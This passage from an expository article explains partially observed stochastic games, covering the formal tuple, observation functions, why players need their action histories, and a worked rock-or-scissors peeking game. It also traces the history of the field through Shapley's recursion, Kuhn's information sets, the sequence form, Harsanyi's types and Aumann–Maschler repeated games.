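# Partially observed stochastic games: definition, observation functions and Bayes-optimal play from observation histories

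## Two players, a hidden state, and what each of them sees

A partially observed stochastic game (POSG) is a mathematical model of two or more players who act, step by step, in a changing situation that they may not fully see. Poker is the standard example. Each player sees their own cards, the cards on the table and everyone's bets, must guess the rest, and chooses the next bet based on everything they have seen in the hand so far. Game theorists, planning researchers and people who train programs by reward (reinforcement learning) all use the model or a close variant. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which everyone sees the whole situation, in 1953, and Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein defined the partially observed kind in 2004.

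One way to play such a game well is equilibrium play, which limits the damage that even the cleverest opponent can do. Another is Bayes-optimal play, which does as well as possible on average against the opponents a player expects to meet, counting the value of what the player will learn about them along the way. The two can lead to different moves even in a tiny game. A game with a hidden rock or a hidden pair of scissors is small enough to work through by hand.

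### From one player to a table of payoffs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a POSG with one player and no hidden state. The player sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an example with a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the player in place, and entering the last cell gives a reward of 1.

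A policy is the rule the player follows to choose actions. In an MDP it gives the probability of each action in each state. In the corridor, the best policy is to walk towards the last cell from everywhere. The return is the total reward over one play. Many writers discount it, so that later rewards count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the best policy's expected return in the corridor is about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the far one. A game that must end after a few steps needs no discount, so its return is the plain sum of the rewards.

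We now add an opponent. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so player 1's return determines the outcome for both.

A normal-form game is written as a table. Each player picks one complete plan, once, without seeing the other's choice, and the cell for that pair of plans gives the payoffs. The table for rock-paper-scissors has three rows and three columns. A player may randomise over plans, in which case the payoff is an average over cells.

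A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against a given opponent policy. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper. Garrido-Merchán points out that a player never needs to randomise to best respond, because the payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of the policies in it and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random, which gives each an expected return of 0 (Murphy 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Randomising matters here because an opponent can beat any predictable choice. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also has the best worst-case return, which is why people think of it as the safe choice.

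Last, Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Multiply the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then rescale so that the results sum to one. Suppose somebody hides rock with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3, and a quick glance names the right item with probability 0.8. If the glance says "rock", the probability of rock becomes

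(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3) = 8/9.

If it says "scissors", the probability of rock falls to 1/3. A single bad glance is enough to make scissors the better bet.

### The game as a tuple

Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, train a neural network to play well against any mixture of known opponents, and they write the two-player zero-sum game as a list of six parts. With a seventh, the distribution over starting states, the game is the tuple (S, O, X, A, P, R, μ), where:

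- S is the set of states.
- O is the set of observations.
- X : S → O × O is the observation function. It turns each state into a pair of observations, the first for player 1 and the second for player 2.
- A is the set of actions.
- P : S × A × A → Δ(S) gives the transitions. Δ(S) means the set of probability distributions over S, so P supplies a probability for every next state, given the current state and both actions.
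- R : S → ℝ × ℝ gives the rewards, in the form (r, −r).
- μ, a member of Δ(S), is the initial distribution.

The game starts in a state s₀ drawn from μ. At time t the state is sₜ, and neither player sees it directly. Player 1 receives oₜ and player 2 receives o′ₜ, where (oₜ, o′ₜ) = X(sₜ). Player 1 then chooses action aₜ and player 2 chooses action a′ₜ, each without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 earns rₜ and player 2 earns −rₜ. Finally, P gives the next state sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats until the game ends.

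Definitions differ in where the reward appears. Murphy places it after the next state and lets it depend on the old state, the actions and the new state. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, remark that the versions are equivalent, so one can pick whichever is most convenient. They also point out that nothing in the tuple guarantees that a player sees its own reward. A thief, for example, may not look inside a stolen wallet until later. For a player to know its score during play, its observations must include that score.

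What can a player base its choice on? Everything it has seen and done so far, and nothing else. Player 1's observation history at time t is

hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

and its policy π gives a probability π(a | hₜ) to each action a, for every history hₜ that could arise. Player 2 has its own history h′ₜ and its own policy π′. A player who keeps the whole sequence, forgetting nothing it has seen or done, has perfect recall.

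Player 1's expected return is J(π, π′) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …], averaged over the starting state, the transitions and both players' random choices. Player 2's expected return is −J(π, π′). Policy π is a best response to π′ if J(π, π′) ≥ J(ρ, π′) for every other policy ρ that player 1 could use. A pair (π, π′) is a Nash equilibrium if, in addition, player 2 cannot lower J(π, π′) by changing policy.

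*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) states that a single player must, in general, condition on the entire sequence of actions and observations to act optimally. This takes much more computation than reacting to the latest observation alone, because the number of possible histories multiplies at every step. But the latest observation can leave out information the player needs. In the glance example, two sequences of two glances can both end in "scissors" and give different probabilities of rock. If both glances show "scissors", the probability drops from 2/3 to 1/9. If the first shows "rock" and the second "scissors", they cancel and the probability returns to 2/3.

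Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, study learners that treat each observation as if it were the true state. They find that partial observation leads to better outcomes sooner in some environments. In one class of environments, it also gets the learners out of a social dilemma, a situation in which each player's selfish choice leaves everyone worse off. These results are for simple learners adapting to one another. Against a fixed opponent, a player with its full history can ignore any extra information, so seeing more cannot lower the best return it can get.

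### What each restriction recovers

The tuple is easier to understand with parts of it switched off. Player 2 drops out if it has only one action, which does nothing, and its reward is ignored. The state is no longer hidden if O is the same set as S and X(s) = (s, s). Garrido-Merchán states these inclusions as a formal proposition, and for one or two players they fill a small grid.

| | Sees the whole state | Sees part of the state |
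|---|---|---|
| One player | Markov decision process (MDP) | Partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) |
| Two players | Stochastic game | Partially observed stochastic game (POSG) |

Players in the bottom left cell see every state but do not automatically see each other's moves. If the rules make moves public, the simplest way to model this is to include the last pair of actions in the state.

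A partially observed stochastic game with only one state and one step is a normal-form game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), which is about programs that plan ahead in games such as poker, gives rock-paper-scissors as an example with empty observation sets. The players see nothing before they choose, and the game ends once they have chosen.

The top row also matters for two-player games. If player 2's policy is fixed, player 1 can treat player 2 as another source of chance, so finding a best response is a one-player problem. According to Garrido-Merchán, if player 2 acts on a memory that player 1 cannot see, this problem is a POMDP whose hidden state includes that memory. The reduction fails once player 2 starts to adapt its policy.

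If both players receive the same reward instead of opposite ones, the model is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). The players now cooperate, but private observations still make coordination difficult, as an example from Garrido-Merchán shows. A victim is behind one of two doors, with equal chances. Two rescuers each receive a private signal that is right with probability 0.8, and each must choose a door. They score 10 if both choose the right door, −10 if both choose the wrong one, and lose points if they choose different doors. If they lose 2 points for splitting up, the best plan is for each to follow its own signal, which scores 5.36 on average. If they lose 20, following the signals scores −0.4 on average, and they do better to ignore the signals and always take the same door, which averages 0. The value of an equally accurate signal therefore depends on what the other player will do,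 which may depend on a signal one cannot see.

### Kinds of observation function

In the tuple above, X is deterministic, so the state fixes exactly what each player sees. X sorts the states into bins for each player, who learns only which bin the state is in. Poker fits this well because each player can't see some of the cards but always sees the others correctly.

Because sensors can be wrong, Barfuss and Mann give each player i a function Oⁱ(s, o), the probability that player i observes o when the state is s. They distinguish two kinds of imperfect observation. If there are as many possible observations as states, the player gets a noisy reading of each state. If there are fewer, the player cannot tell some states apart, even without noise.

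Murphy's version also lets observations depend on the last actions, since where a player looks affects what they see. Kovařík and colleagues let the observation depend on the old state, the actions and the new state. They also split each observation into a private part and a public part, such as a card turned face up, that everybody knows everybody received. Removing the labels "private" and "public" leaves an ordinary POSG with the same strategic content, but makes it harder to work out what is common knowledge.

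The least familiar variation is whether the players' observations can be correlated given the state and the actions. Murphy draws each player's observation separately. Garrido-Merchán instead uses one joint distribution over the pair of observations, arguing that correlated noise is common. Suppose two players each receive a reading that is right with probability 0.8. If they use separate instruments with independent errors, both readings are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they read the same instrument, both are wrong with probability 0.2. Each player's own readings have the same distribution in both cases, but a player who knows the instrument is shared also knows what the opponent has just seen, which helps considerably in guessing the opponent's next move.

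Do these differences matter? Less than one might think, because noise can move into the state. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, spell out the trick for one player. Replace each state s by a pair (s, z), where z is the observation the player has just received. Let the transition choose the new state and the new observation together, multiplying the two probabilities:

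P̂((s₁, z₁) | (s, z), a) = P(s₁ | s, a) × Oⁱ(z₁ | s₁, a).

Then define a new observation function that simply reads off z. It is deterministic, because all the chance now sits in the transitions.

For two players, the new state is a triple (s, o, o′), and the joint probability of the two observations replaces the probability of a single observation. Each player sees only its own observation, so neither gains information. Every pair of policies produces the same histories with the same probabilities as before, so expected returns don't change. The construction handles correlated noise and dependence on the last actions in the same way. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) carries it out with separate observations for the player and for an adversarial "nature", and Kovařík and colleagues make the same point for games in a footnote. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs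 and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) treats the one-player version as folklore that is easy to prove but hard to find in print. The construction multiplies the number of states by the number of possible observation pairs, which is acceptable for a definition, and it lets X be a plain function from S to O × O without loss of generality.

### Why a player must remember its own actions

The history hₜ contains the actions a₀, a₁ and so on as well as the observations. Why include the actions, when the player chose them and presumably knows what they were?

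The player knows its own actions, and they change what its observations mean. The earlier glance is right with probability 0.8. Suppose the player can also look through a trick mirror that shows the wrong item with probability 0.8. With a prior of 2/3 on rock, the reading "rock" raises the probability of rock to 8/9 after a straight look but lowers it to 1/3 after a look in the mirror. A player who recorded only the reading, and forgot which way it had looked, could not tell these cases apart.

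A player with a deterministic policy needs to remember only its observations, because it can use the policy to reconstruct its past actions from them. A player who randomises cannot do this, and equilibrium policies often randomise. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) accordingly defines the observation history, the action history and the action-observation history separately. Liu and colleagues condition the policy only on observations. The two conventions agree if each observation includes the player's own last action, which one can always arrange by storing that action in the state.

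### The peeking game

In the small game promised at the start, player 2 secretly picks rock or scissors, but not paper. Player 1 may then peek up to twice, and each peek identifies the item correctly with probability 0.8. Each peek moves 0.1 from player 1's payoff to player 2's. Player 1 then plays rock, paper or scissors under the usual rules and earns +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, while player 2 earns the opposite.

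The players in this game take turns, but in a POSG both act at every step. To write the game as a tuple, we can follow Kovařík and colleagues, who give any player not on the move a "noop" action that does nothing. The parts of the tuple are then as follows.

- S has 17 states. One is the start. Ten have the form (item, peeks so far, latest reading): for each of the two items there is one state before any peek, two after the first and two after the second. The other six are final states, recording the hidden item and the item shown.
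- A contains hide rock, hide scissors, peek, show rock, show paper, show scissors and noop. Only some are legal in each state, and nobody may peek a third time.
- P moves the start to (item, 0, none) once player 2 has hidden the item. A peek adds one to the count and enters a fresh reading, the true item with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Showing an item leads to the matching final state.
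- X shows player 1 the number of peeks and the latest reading. It shows player 2 the hidden item and the number of peeks. In a final state both players see everything.
- O is the set of all these views.
- R is (−0.1, +0.1) in any state reached by a peek, the result of the contest in a final state, and (0, 0) elsewhere.
- μ puts probability 1 on the start.

The peeks are noisy, but X is deterministic because the noise is in P. The state stores only the latest reading, so if player 1 peeks twice, the first reading remains only in player 1's observation history. A policy that used only the current observation would ignore the first reading.

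For example, if player 2 hides scissors and player 1 peeks once and then shows rock, the return is −0.1 + 1 = 0.9.

The game also has a normal form. In the general construction Murphy describes, each deterministic policy becomes one row or column of a table whose cells hold expected returns. Player 2 has two plans and Player 1 has 147. Three of Player 1's plans show an item at once. The other 12 × 12 = 144 begin with a peek and assign one of 12 continuations to each of the two possible readings. Three of these continuations show an item, and the other 3 × 3 = 9 peek again and then show an item that depends on the second reading. The table is correct, but each row combines a whole sequence of decisions into a single choice, including the decision to give up some return for information. Liu and colleagues say they work with POSGs rather than normal-form games for this reason, since they want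 policies that benefit from what is learned during play.

Without the peeks only three rows are left, and the equilibrium takes a few lines. These are player 1's payoffs.

| Player 1 shows | Player 2 hid rock | Player 2 hid scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 |

Whatever player 2 has hidden, rock earns player 1 exactly one point more than scissors, so player 1 should never show scissors and only has to choose between rock and paper.

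Let q be the probability that player 2 hides rock. Player 1 earns 1 − q on average by showing rock and q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 by showing paper. Player 1 will choose whichever is larger, so player 2 wants to make the larger of the two as small as possible. As q rises, the first payoff falls and the second rises, so player 2 does best by making them equal. Setting 1 − q = 2q − 1 gives q = 2/3, and player 1 then earns 1/3 on average either way.

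Player 1's policy follows from the same reasoning. Let p be the probability that player 1 shows rock, with paper the rest of the time. Player 1 earns 1 − p on average if player 2 hid rock, and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if player 2 hid scissors. These are equal at p = 2/3, so in equilibrium each player picks rock with probability 2/3, and player 1 again wins 1/3 of a point per game on average. The game favours player 1 because player 2 is not allowed to hide paper.

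Suppose instead that player 2 hides each item half the time. Showing rock then earns 1/2, showing paper earns 0 and showing scissors earns −1/2, so the best response is to show rock every time. The equilibrium policy earns 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. It earns the same against any opponent, so it is safe but gains nothing extra from a weak one.

Always showing rock therefore beats equilibrium play by 1/6 of a point per game, as long as player 2 keeps tossing the coin. If player 2 notices and hides rock every time, always showing rock earns 0, while the equilibrium policy still earns 1/3.

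## 1953 to 1968: from tables of payoffs to moves made with hidden information

By 1950 John von Neumann had proved that every finite two-player zero-sum payoff table, such as the one for rock-paper-scissors, has a value, an average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can stop player 1 from exceeding. The value of the contest without peeks, for example, is 1/3. We write val[M] for the value of a table M. Over the next two decades mathematicians and economists extended this idea to games with several steps in which the players do not all know the same things.

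### Shapley's recursion

In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) described a game with several states, each with its own table of payoffs. Both players see the current state, choose at the same time, and collect the payoff in the cell given by their choices. The game then either ends or moves to another state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and both choices. Shapley required some chance of ending at every step, whatever the players do. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, remark that this is another way to describe discounting. For example, a 10% chance of ending after each step weights later rewards exactly as a discount factor of 0.9 does.

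Suppose somebody already knew v(s′), the value of each state s′ that might come next. The present step would then be an ordinary table, with the future folded into its cells, and the value of the present state s would be the value of that table:

v(s) = val[ R(s, a, a′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, a′) v(s′) ].

The sum is over the next states. The two players' actions are a and a′, and R is player 1's reward. The probabilities P add up to less than 1 because the game may end.

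Because v appears on both sides of the formula, Shapley starts with any guess for v, puts it on the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess, and repeats. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, goes through the proof that this converges. Let c be the smallest chance of ending at any step. If no cell of a table changes by more than d, the table's value changes by at most d, because each player can keep its old mixture and lose no more than d. Take two guesses for v that differ by at most d in any state. The recursion multiplies their difference by probabilities that sum to at most 1 − c, so the cells differ by at most (1 − c)d, and so do the new guesses. Each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − c of the gap, so all starting guesses converge to the same v, which is the only solution.

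That solution is also the value of the actual game. If the first guess is zero everywhere, t rounds of the recursion give the value of a game that stops after t steps. If M is the largest possible payoff in a single step, everything after step t is worth at most (1 − c)ᵗM/c, which goes to zero as t grows.

For example, we can add a rule to the contest without peeks. If player 1 wins with paper, the players play again with probability 1/2, and any other result ends the game. The cell for paper against rock changes from 1 to 1 + v/2, and the recursion becomes v = (2 + v)/(6 + v). Starting from 0, the guesses are 0.3333, 0.3684, 0.3719 and 0.3722, and the limit is 0.3723. Player 2 now risks a larger loss by hiding rock, so does it with probability 0.63 instead of 0.67. Player 1 shows rock with probability 0.69 instead of 0.67.

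These probabilities are the same in the first contest and in the fifth. Shapley proved that, in general, each player has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Attia and Oliu-Barton define a strategy as a rule that may depend on every state and every pair of actions so far. With three states and three actions each, there are about 23 trillion such histories by the tenth step. A player can ignore them and still play optimally, because the past can affect the future only through the current state, which both players see.

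Attia and Oliu-Barton note that a value still exists when players care about their average reward over a long game instead of discounting later rewards, but that its existence depends on the players observing the rewards as they play.

Hiding the state breaks the recursion because the cells contain v(s′), which both players can look up only if both see s′. If they see different things, they may disagree about which table they are playing, and each must also consider what the other thinks.

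### Kuhn's information sets

Also in 1953, Harold Kuhn worked with game trees. A tree has a node for every situation that can arise, branches for the moves available there, and payoffs at the tips. At some nodes, chance determines the move. Information sets represent what a player does not know. Each is a group of nodes that the player on the move cannot tell apart, so the player must behave the same way at all of them.

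In the peeking game, player 2 moves at the root and hides rock or scissors. Player 1 is then at one of two nodes without knowing which, and these two nodes form an information set. Player 1 has two information sets after one peek, one for each reading, and four after two peeks. Each contains one node where the item is rock and one where it is scissors, so player 1 has 14 nodes in 7 information sets. Player 2 has one information set, which contains only the root.

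A game tree can also represent simultaneous moves. One player moves first and the other moves without seeing that choice, so the order makes no difference. Rock-paper-scissors is a tree with one information set for each player.

Kuhn's information sets are part of the description of the game, whereas in a POSG they follow from the observation function. Garrido-Merchán points out that if the players have perfect recall, an information set corresponds to a player's history of observations and own actions.

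A player can randomise in two ways. In a mixed strategy, it draws a complete plan at random before the game and follows it. Each plan fixes a move for every information set the player might reach. In a behavioural strategy, which is the same thing as a policy π(a | h), the player randomises separately at each information set it reaches. Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, written at the RAND Corporation, credits behavioural strategies to Kuhn and suggests they are useful because they make solving a game considerably easier in a number of cases.

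Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall loses nothing by using behavioural strategies instead of mixed ones. For every mixed strategy, there is a behavioural strategy that reaches every node with the same probability, whatever the opponent does.

The translation is simple. Take the plans that are compatible with the player having got to an information set, and ask what share of their probability goes to each move there. Suppose player 1 in the peeking game uses three plans:

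- with probability 1/2, show rock at once;
- with probability 1/4, peek once, then show paper after the reading "rock" and rock after "scissors";
- with probability 1/4, peek once, then show rock whatever the reading.

At the start, the equivalent policy peeks with probability 1/2 and otherwise shows rock. After the reading "rock", the first plan is ruled out because it never leads to that reading. The other two plans are equally likely, so the policy shows paper or rock with probability 1/2 each. After the reading "scissors", it always shows rock.

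To do this calculation, a player must know which of its plans could have led to the present information set, so it must remember its own earlier moves. Suppose player 2 secretly bets on left or right. Player 1 then names a side, forgets which, and names a side again. Player 1 earns 1 if it named the same side twice and player 2 bet on the other side, and 0 otherwise.

With a mixed strategy, player 1 tosses a coin before the game and writes down either "left, left" or "right, right". The player earns 1/2 on average whatever the bet. With a behavioural strategy, player 1 says left with probability x the first time and y the second, earning xy on average if the bet was on right and (1 − x)(1 − y) if it was on left. The player can then guarantee at most 1/4, by setting x = y = 1/2. The mixed strategy does better because the written plan makes the two moves match even though the player doesn't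 remember the first when making the second.

Thompson's proof that the equivalence requires perfect recall uses the same construction. It mixes two plans equally so that play can reach two endings but never a third, and any coin-tossing policy that can reach both endings must sometimes reach the third. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) reports that Kuhn proved this direction too, although most textbooks leave it out. The paper also extends the theorem to players who do not know every move that the game allows. Perfect recall is not enough for these players, because a player who cannot explain how it reached its current position might invent a past that never happened. The paper adds a condition that rules this out.

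Thompson mentions that a "player" may be a team whose members cannot talk during play. Such a player can forget, because one member does not know what another has done. If each player in a POSG keeps its whole history, then by Kuhn's theorem, considering only policies of the form π(a | h) involves no loss of generality.

### Writing a sequential game as a table

In a one-shot table each player chooses only once, so player 1 learns what player 2 did too late to use the information. In the peeking game, player 1 gets a reading before choosing what to show.

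One can still write any finite sequential game as a table if each row is a complete plan. In the peeking game, one row is "Peek once, show paper after 'rock' and rock after 'scissors'", which already includes player 1's reaction to what they will see.

Player 1 has 147 such rows. Each additional peek turns N plans into 3 + N × N, so the count is 3 with no peeks, 12 with one and 147 with two. A third would make it 21,612, and a fourth would take it past 467 million.

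These counts leave out moves that a plan's earlier choices make irrelevant, such as what to do after a second peek if player 1 never takes a first. Game theorists call the result the reduced normal form. If each plan specified a move at all seven information sets, there would be 5,184 plans.

Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, give the general count for a player who acts at every step. A plan is a tree, with an action at the root, a branch for each observation that might follow, and a smaller plan at the end of each branch. If there are Q plans for t steps, A actions and O observations, there are

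A × Q^O

plans for t + 1 steps. With 2 actions and 2 observations, the count goes 2, 8, 128 and 32,768. The last number, for four steps, is 2¹⁵, because a four-step tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 places to put an action and two choices for each. Five steps give 2³¹, which is more than two billion. The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of histories.

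Even a small poker game has the same problem. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* uses as an example a simplified poker game of Kuhn's that has 13 information sets and 8,192 plans.

The table has the same equilibrium payoffs as the tree, but it discards the timing of what a player learns. In twelve rows, including our example, player 1 peeks and then shows paper after "rock". These rows differ only in what player 1 does after "scissors". A method that treats the 147 rows as unrelated options has to find out separately for each of the twelve whether to show paper after "rock". In the tree, this is one decision at one information set. The difference also matters for programs that choose among whole policies from a population.

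### The sequence form

Behavioural strategies would avoid the problem, since player 1 needs only a few probabilities for each of its seven information sets. But the payoff then contains products of player 1's own probabilities. The chance of peeking and then showing paper after "rock" is the probability of peeking multiplied by the probability of paper given that reading. Products like these make the problem nonlinear, and the standard method for solving zero-sum tables, linear programming, no longer applies. (A linear program maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums, and computers solve very large ones.)

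Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel found a way around this in 1994. Von Stengel also credits the Russian mathematician Romanovskii, who had published the linear program in the early 1960s. The method treats each product as a single variable. Each sequence of player 1's own moves has one weight, the probability that player 1 makes all the choices in that sequence if player 2 and chance allow it.

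In the peeking game, the first constraint is

w(rock) + w(paper) + w(scissors) + w(peek) = 1.

After the reading "rock", player 1 has the same four options, and the weights of the sequences that continue from there must sum to w(peek). The weights of the sequences that continue from the reading "scissors" must also sum to w(peek). Both sums equal the full w(peek) because chance is included in the payoffs, not the weights. For the sequence "peek, see 'rock', show paper", the payoff entry against a hidden rock is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72, and the entry against hidden scissors is 0.2 × (−1 − 0.1) = −0.22.

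The expected payoff is now linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed, as it is for a table. Dividing a sequence's weight by the weight of the same sequence without its last action gives the policy's probability for that action. In the three-plan mixture above, w(peek) is 1/2 and the weight of peeking and then showing paper after "rock" is 1/4, so the probability of paper at that information set is 1/2.

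Perfect recall is essential here too, because the constraint for an information set uses the weight of the player's own moves that led to it. This makes sense only if the same sequence of those moves leads to every node in the set.

Finding a best response is now a linear program. Von Stengel takes its dual, a companion program with the same optimal value. The dual has one variable for each information set plus one for the start. Each variable is at least the immediate payoff of any move available there plus the values of the information sets that may follow. This closely resembles Shapley's recursion, except that the values belong to one player's information sets rather than to states that both players see. If player 2's weights also become variables, the constraints remain linear, and a single program solves the whole game.

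| Peeks allowed | Player 1's information sets | Rows in the table | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 7 | 147 | 25 |
| 3 | 15 | 21,612 | 53 |
| 4 | 31 | 467,078,547 | 109 |

(The count of sequences includes the empty one, whose weight is always 1.)

The program grows in proportion to the size of the tree, far more slowly than the table, but the tree still roughly doubles with every extra peek. In a long game with many observations, even listing the histories is too much work.

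### Harsanyi's types

So far the players have known the game tree and the payoffs at its tips, even if they did not know which node they were at. John Harsanyi dropped this assumption in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*, published in three parts in 1967 and 1968. His players may be uncertain about each other's payoffs, what strategies the others have available, and what the others know.

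This could lead to an endless regress, in which player 1 does not know player 2's payoffs, player 2 does not know what player 1 believes about them, and so on. Harsanyi's solution is to start the game with a lottery that draws the unknown quantities from a probability distribution everybody knows. Each player sees only part of the result, which game theorists call the player's type. This turns uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about a chance move, which Kuhn's trees can already represent. In the second part of his paper, Harsanyi (1968) showed that the Nash equilibria of this new game give equilibria of the original one.

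For example, suppose that in the peeking game without peeks, player 2 is one of two types with equal probability. One type gets a 10-point bonus for hiding rock, which outweighs any result of the contest, so it always hides rock. The ordinary type has the usual payoffs. Player 2 knows its type, but player 1 doesn't.

In equilibrium, the ordinary type hides rock with probability only 1/3. The overall probability of rock is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, as before, and player 1 still shows rock with probability 2/3. The ordinary type's own payoffs have not changed, but it behaves differently because player 1 might mistake it for the bonus type. If the bonus type has probability 0.9, player 1 always shows paper, the ordinary type always hides scissors, and player 1 earns 0.8 on average.

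In the POSG tuple, the types are part of the starting state, μ is the lottery, and the observation function shows each player its own type. Garrido-Merchán identifies this with a familiar step in one-player problems, where treating an unknown parameter of an MDP as a hidden part of the state turns the MDP into a POMDP.

In most of the paper, Harsanyi assumes that the players' beliefs are consistent, which means that they could all have come from the same known lottery. This excludes players who simply disagree about the odds. Player 1 is unsure of the opponent's type. Harsanyi's types differ in their payoffs and information, but each plays its part in an equilibrium. An opponent prior instead assigns probabilities directly to policies, which may be foolish.

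### Aumann and Maschler: using a secret gives it away

A player benefits from knowing their type only by acting on it, but an opponent who sees the action can learn about the type. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in reports written between 1966 and 1968. In their game, chance picks one of several payoff tables, and only player 1 learns which. The players then use the same table repeatedly. Each sees the other's moves, but player 2 does not see the payoffs.

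Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018) introduces the subject through small zero-sum examples with two states, a and b. In the example below, each state occurs with probability 1/2, and the entries are player 1's payoffs.

| Player 1 plays | State a, Left | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

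If there is only one round, player 1 should use the secret and play Top in state a and Bottom in state b. Player 2 has to guess between Left and Right, and player 1 earns 1/2 on average. If there are more rounds, player 1's first move reveals the state, so from the second round on player 2 plays Right in state a and Left in state b, and player 1 earns 0.

Player 1 can instead ignore the secret and toss a fair coin between Top and Bottom in every round. This earns 1/4 per round on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 learns nothing about the secret. Over 100 rounds, that is 25 points, against a total of 1/2 for using the secret immediately. Ignoring the secret for 99 rounds and using it in the last, when player 2 can no longer respond, raises the total to 25.25. Player 1 can earn slightly more than that by revealing a little of the secret in the rounds before the last.

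Hiding everything is not always best in a long game, and Aumann and Maschler found exactly when it is. Let p be player 2's probability that the state is a. Let u(p) be the value of a single round if player 1 ignores the secret, so that both players face the average of the two tables. Here the average table has p and 1 − p on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so u(p) = p(1 − p). Let Cav u be the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below u, like a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value per round of the infinitely repeated game is Cav u(p).

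Player 1 can reach the curve by revealing the right amount of its secret. By making a particular first move more likely in one state than in the other, it can shift player 2's belief from p to one of two other beliefs that average to p. It then ignores the secret and earns u at the resulting belief. Choosing the two beliefs well gives a point on the string.

In the long run, player 1 cannot average more than Cav u per round, because player 2's belief can move only a limited amount over the whole game. The belief must stay between 0 and 1, and on average its next value equals its present one. In almost all rounds, player 1's moves must therefore reveal almost nothing, and player 1 earns about u at the current belief. Any excess over Cav u per round shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds.

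The argument assumes that player 2 knows player 1's policy, which it needs to update its belief, but player 1 may be bluffing. For the infinite game, Aumann and Maschler therefore gave player 2 a policy that does not rely on a belief. The policy tracks the average loss player 2 would have had so far in each possible state, and chooses moves to control all of these averages at once.

In the example above, u is already concave, so the string lies on the graph and Cav u(1/2) = 1/4. In the infinitely repeated game, player 1 can do no better than ignore what it knows. If we change both 1s in the table to −1, then u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is convex, and the string above it is flat at 0. Player 1 should now use what it knows, playing Bottom in state a and Top in state b. This reveals the state to player 2 without lowering player 1's payoff.

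The most interesting games are in between:

| Player 1 plays | State a, Left | State a, Middle | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Middle | State b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Again the two states are equally likely. If player 1 ignores the secret, player 2 always plays Right, and the payoffs average 0. If player 1 reveals the secret, player 2 plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and player 1 again earns 0.

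Now suppose player 1 picks a row at random before the first round and plays it for the whole game. In state a it picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in state b the probabilities are reversed. After seeing Top, player 2 believes the state is a with probability 3/4. On average it then loses 4 × 3/4 = 3 per round by playing Left, 4 × 1/4 = 1 by playing Middle, and 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 by playing Right. The Bottom case is symmetric. Player 1 therefore earns at least 1 per round, which is also the value of Cav u at even odds, by giving player 2 a signal that is correct three times out of four.

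These results assume that players care about the long-run average payoff. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) let the payoff be any function of the infinite sequence of moves that does not change when finitely many moves do. The most that player 1 can guarantee is still the concavified value. But they give an example in which player 2 cannot hold player 1 to that amount, so the game has no value.

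## 1965 to 1973: one player's belief replaces its history

Shapley's recursion requires a state that the players can see. With only one player, the player can instead calculate the probability of each state and use these probabilities where Shapley used the state.

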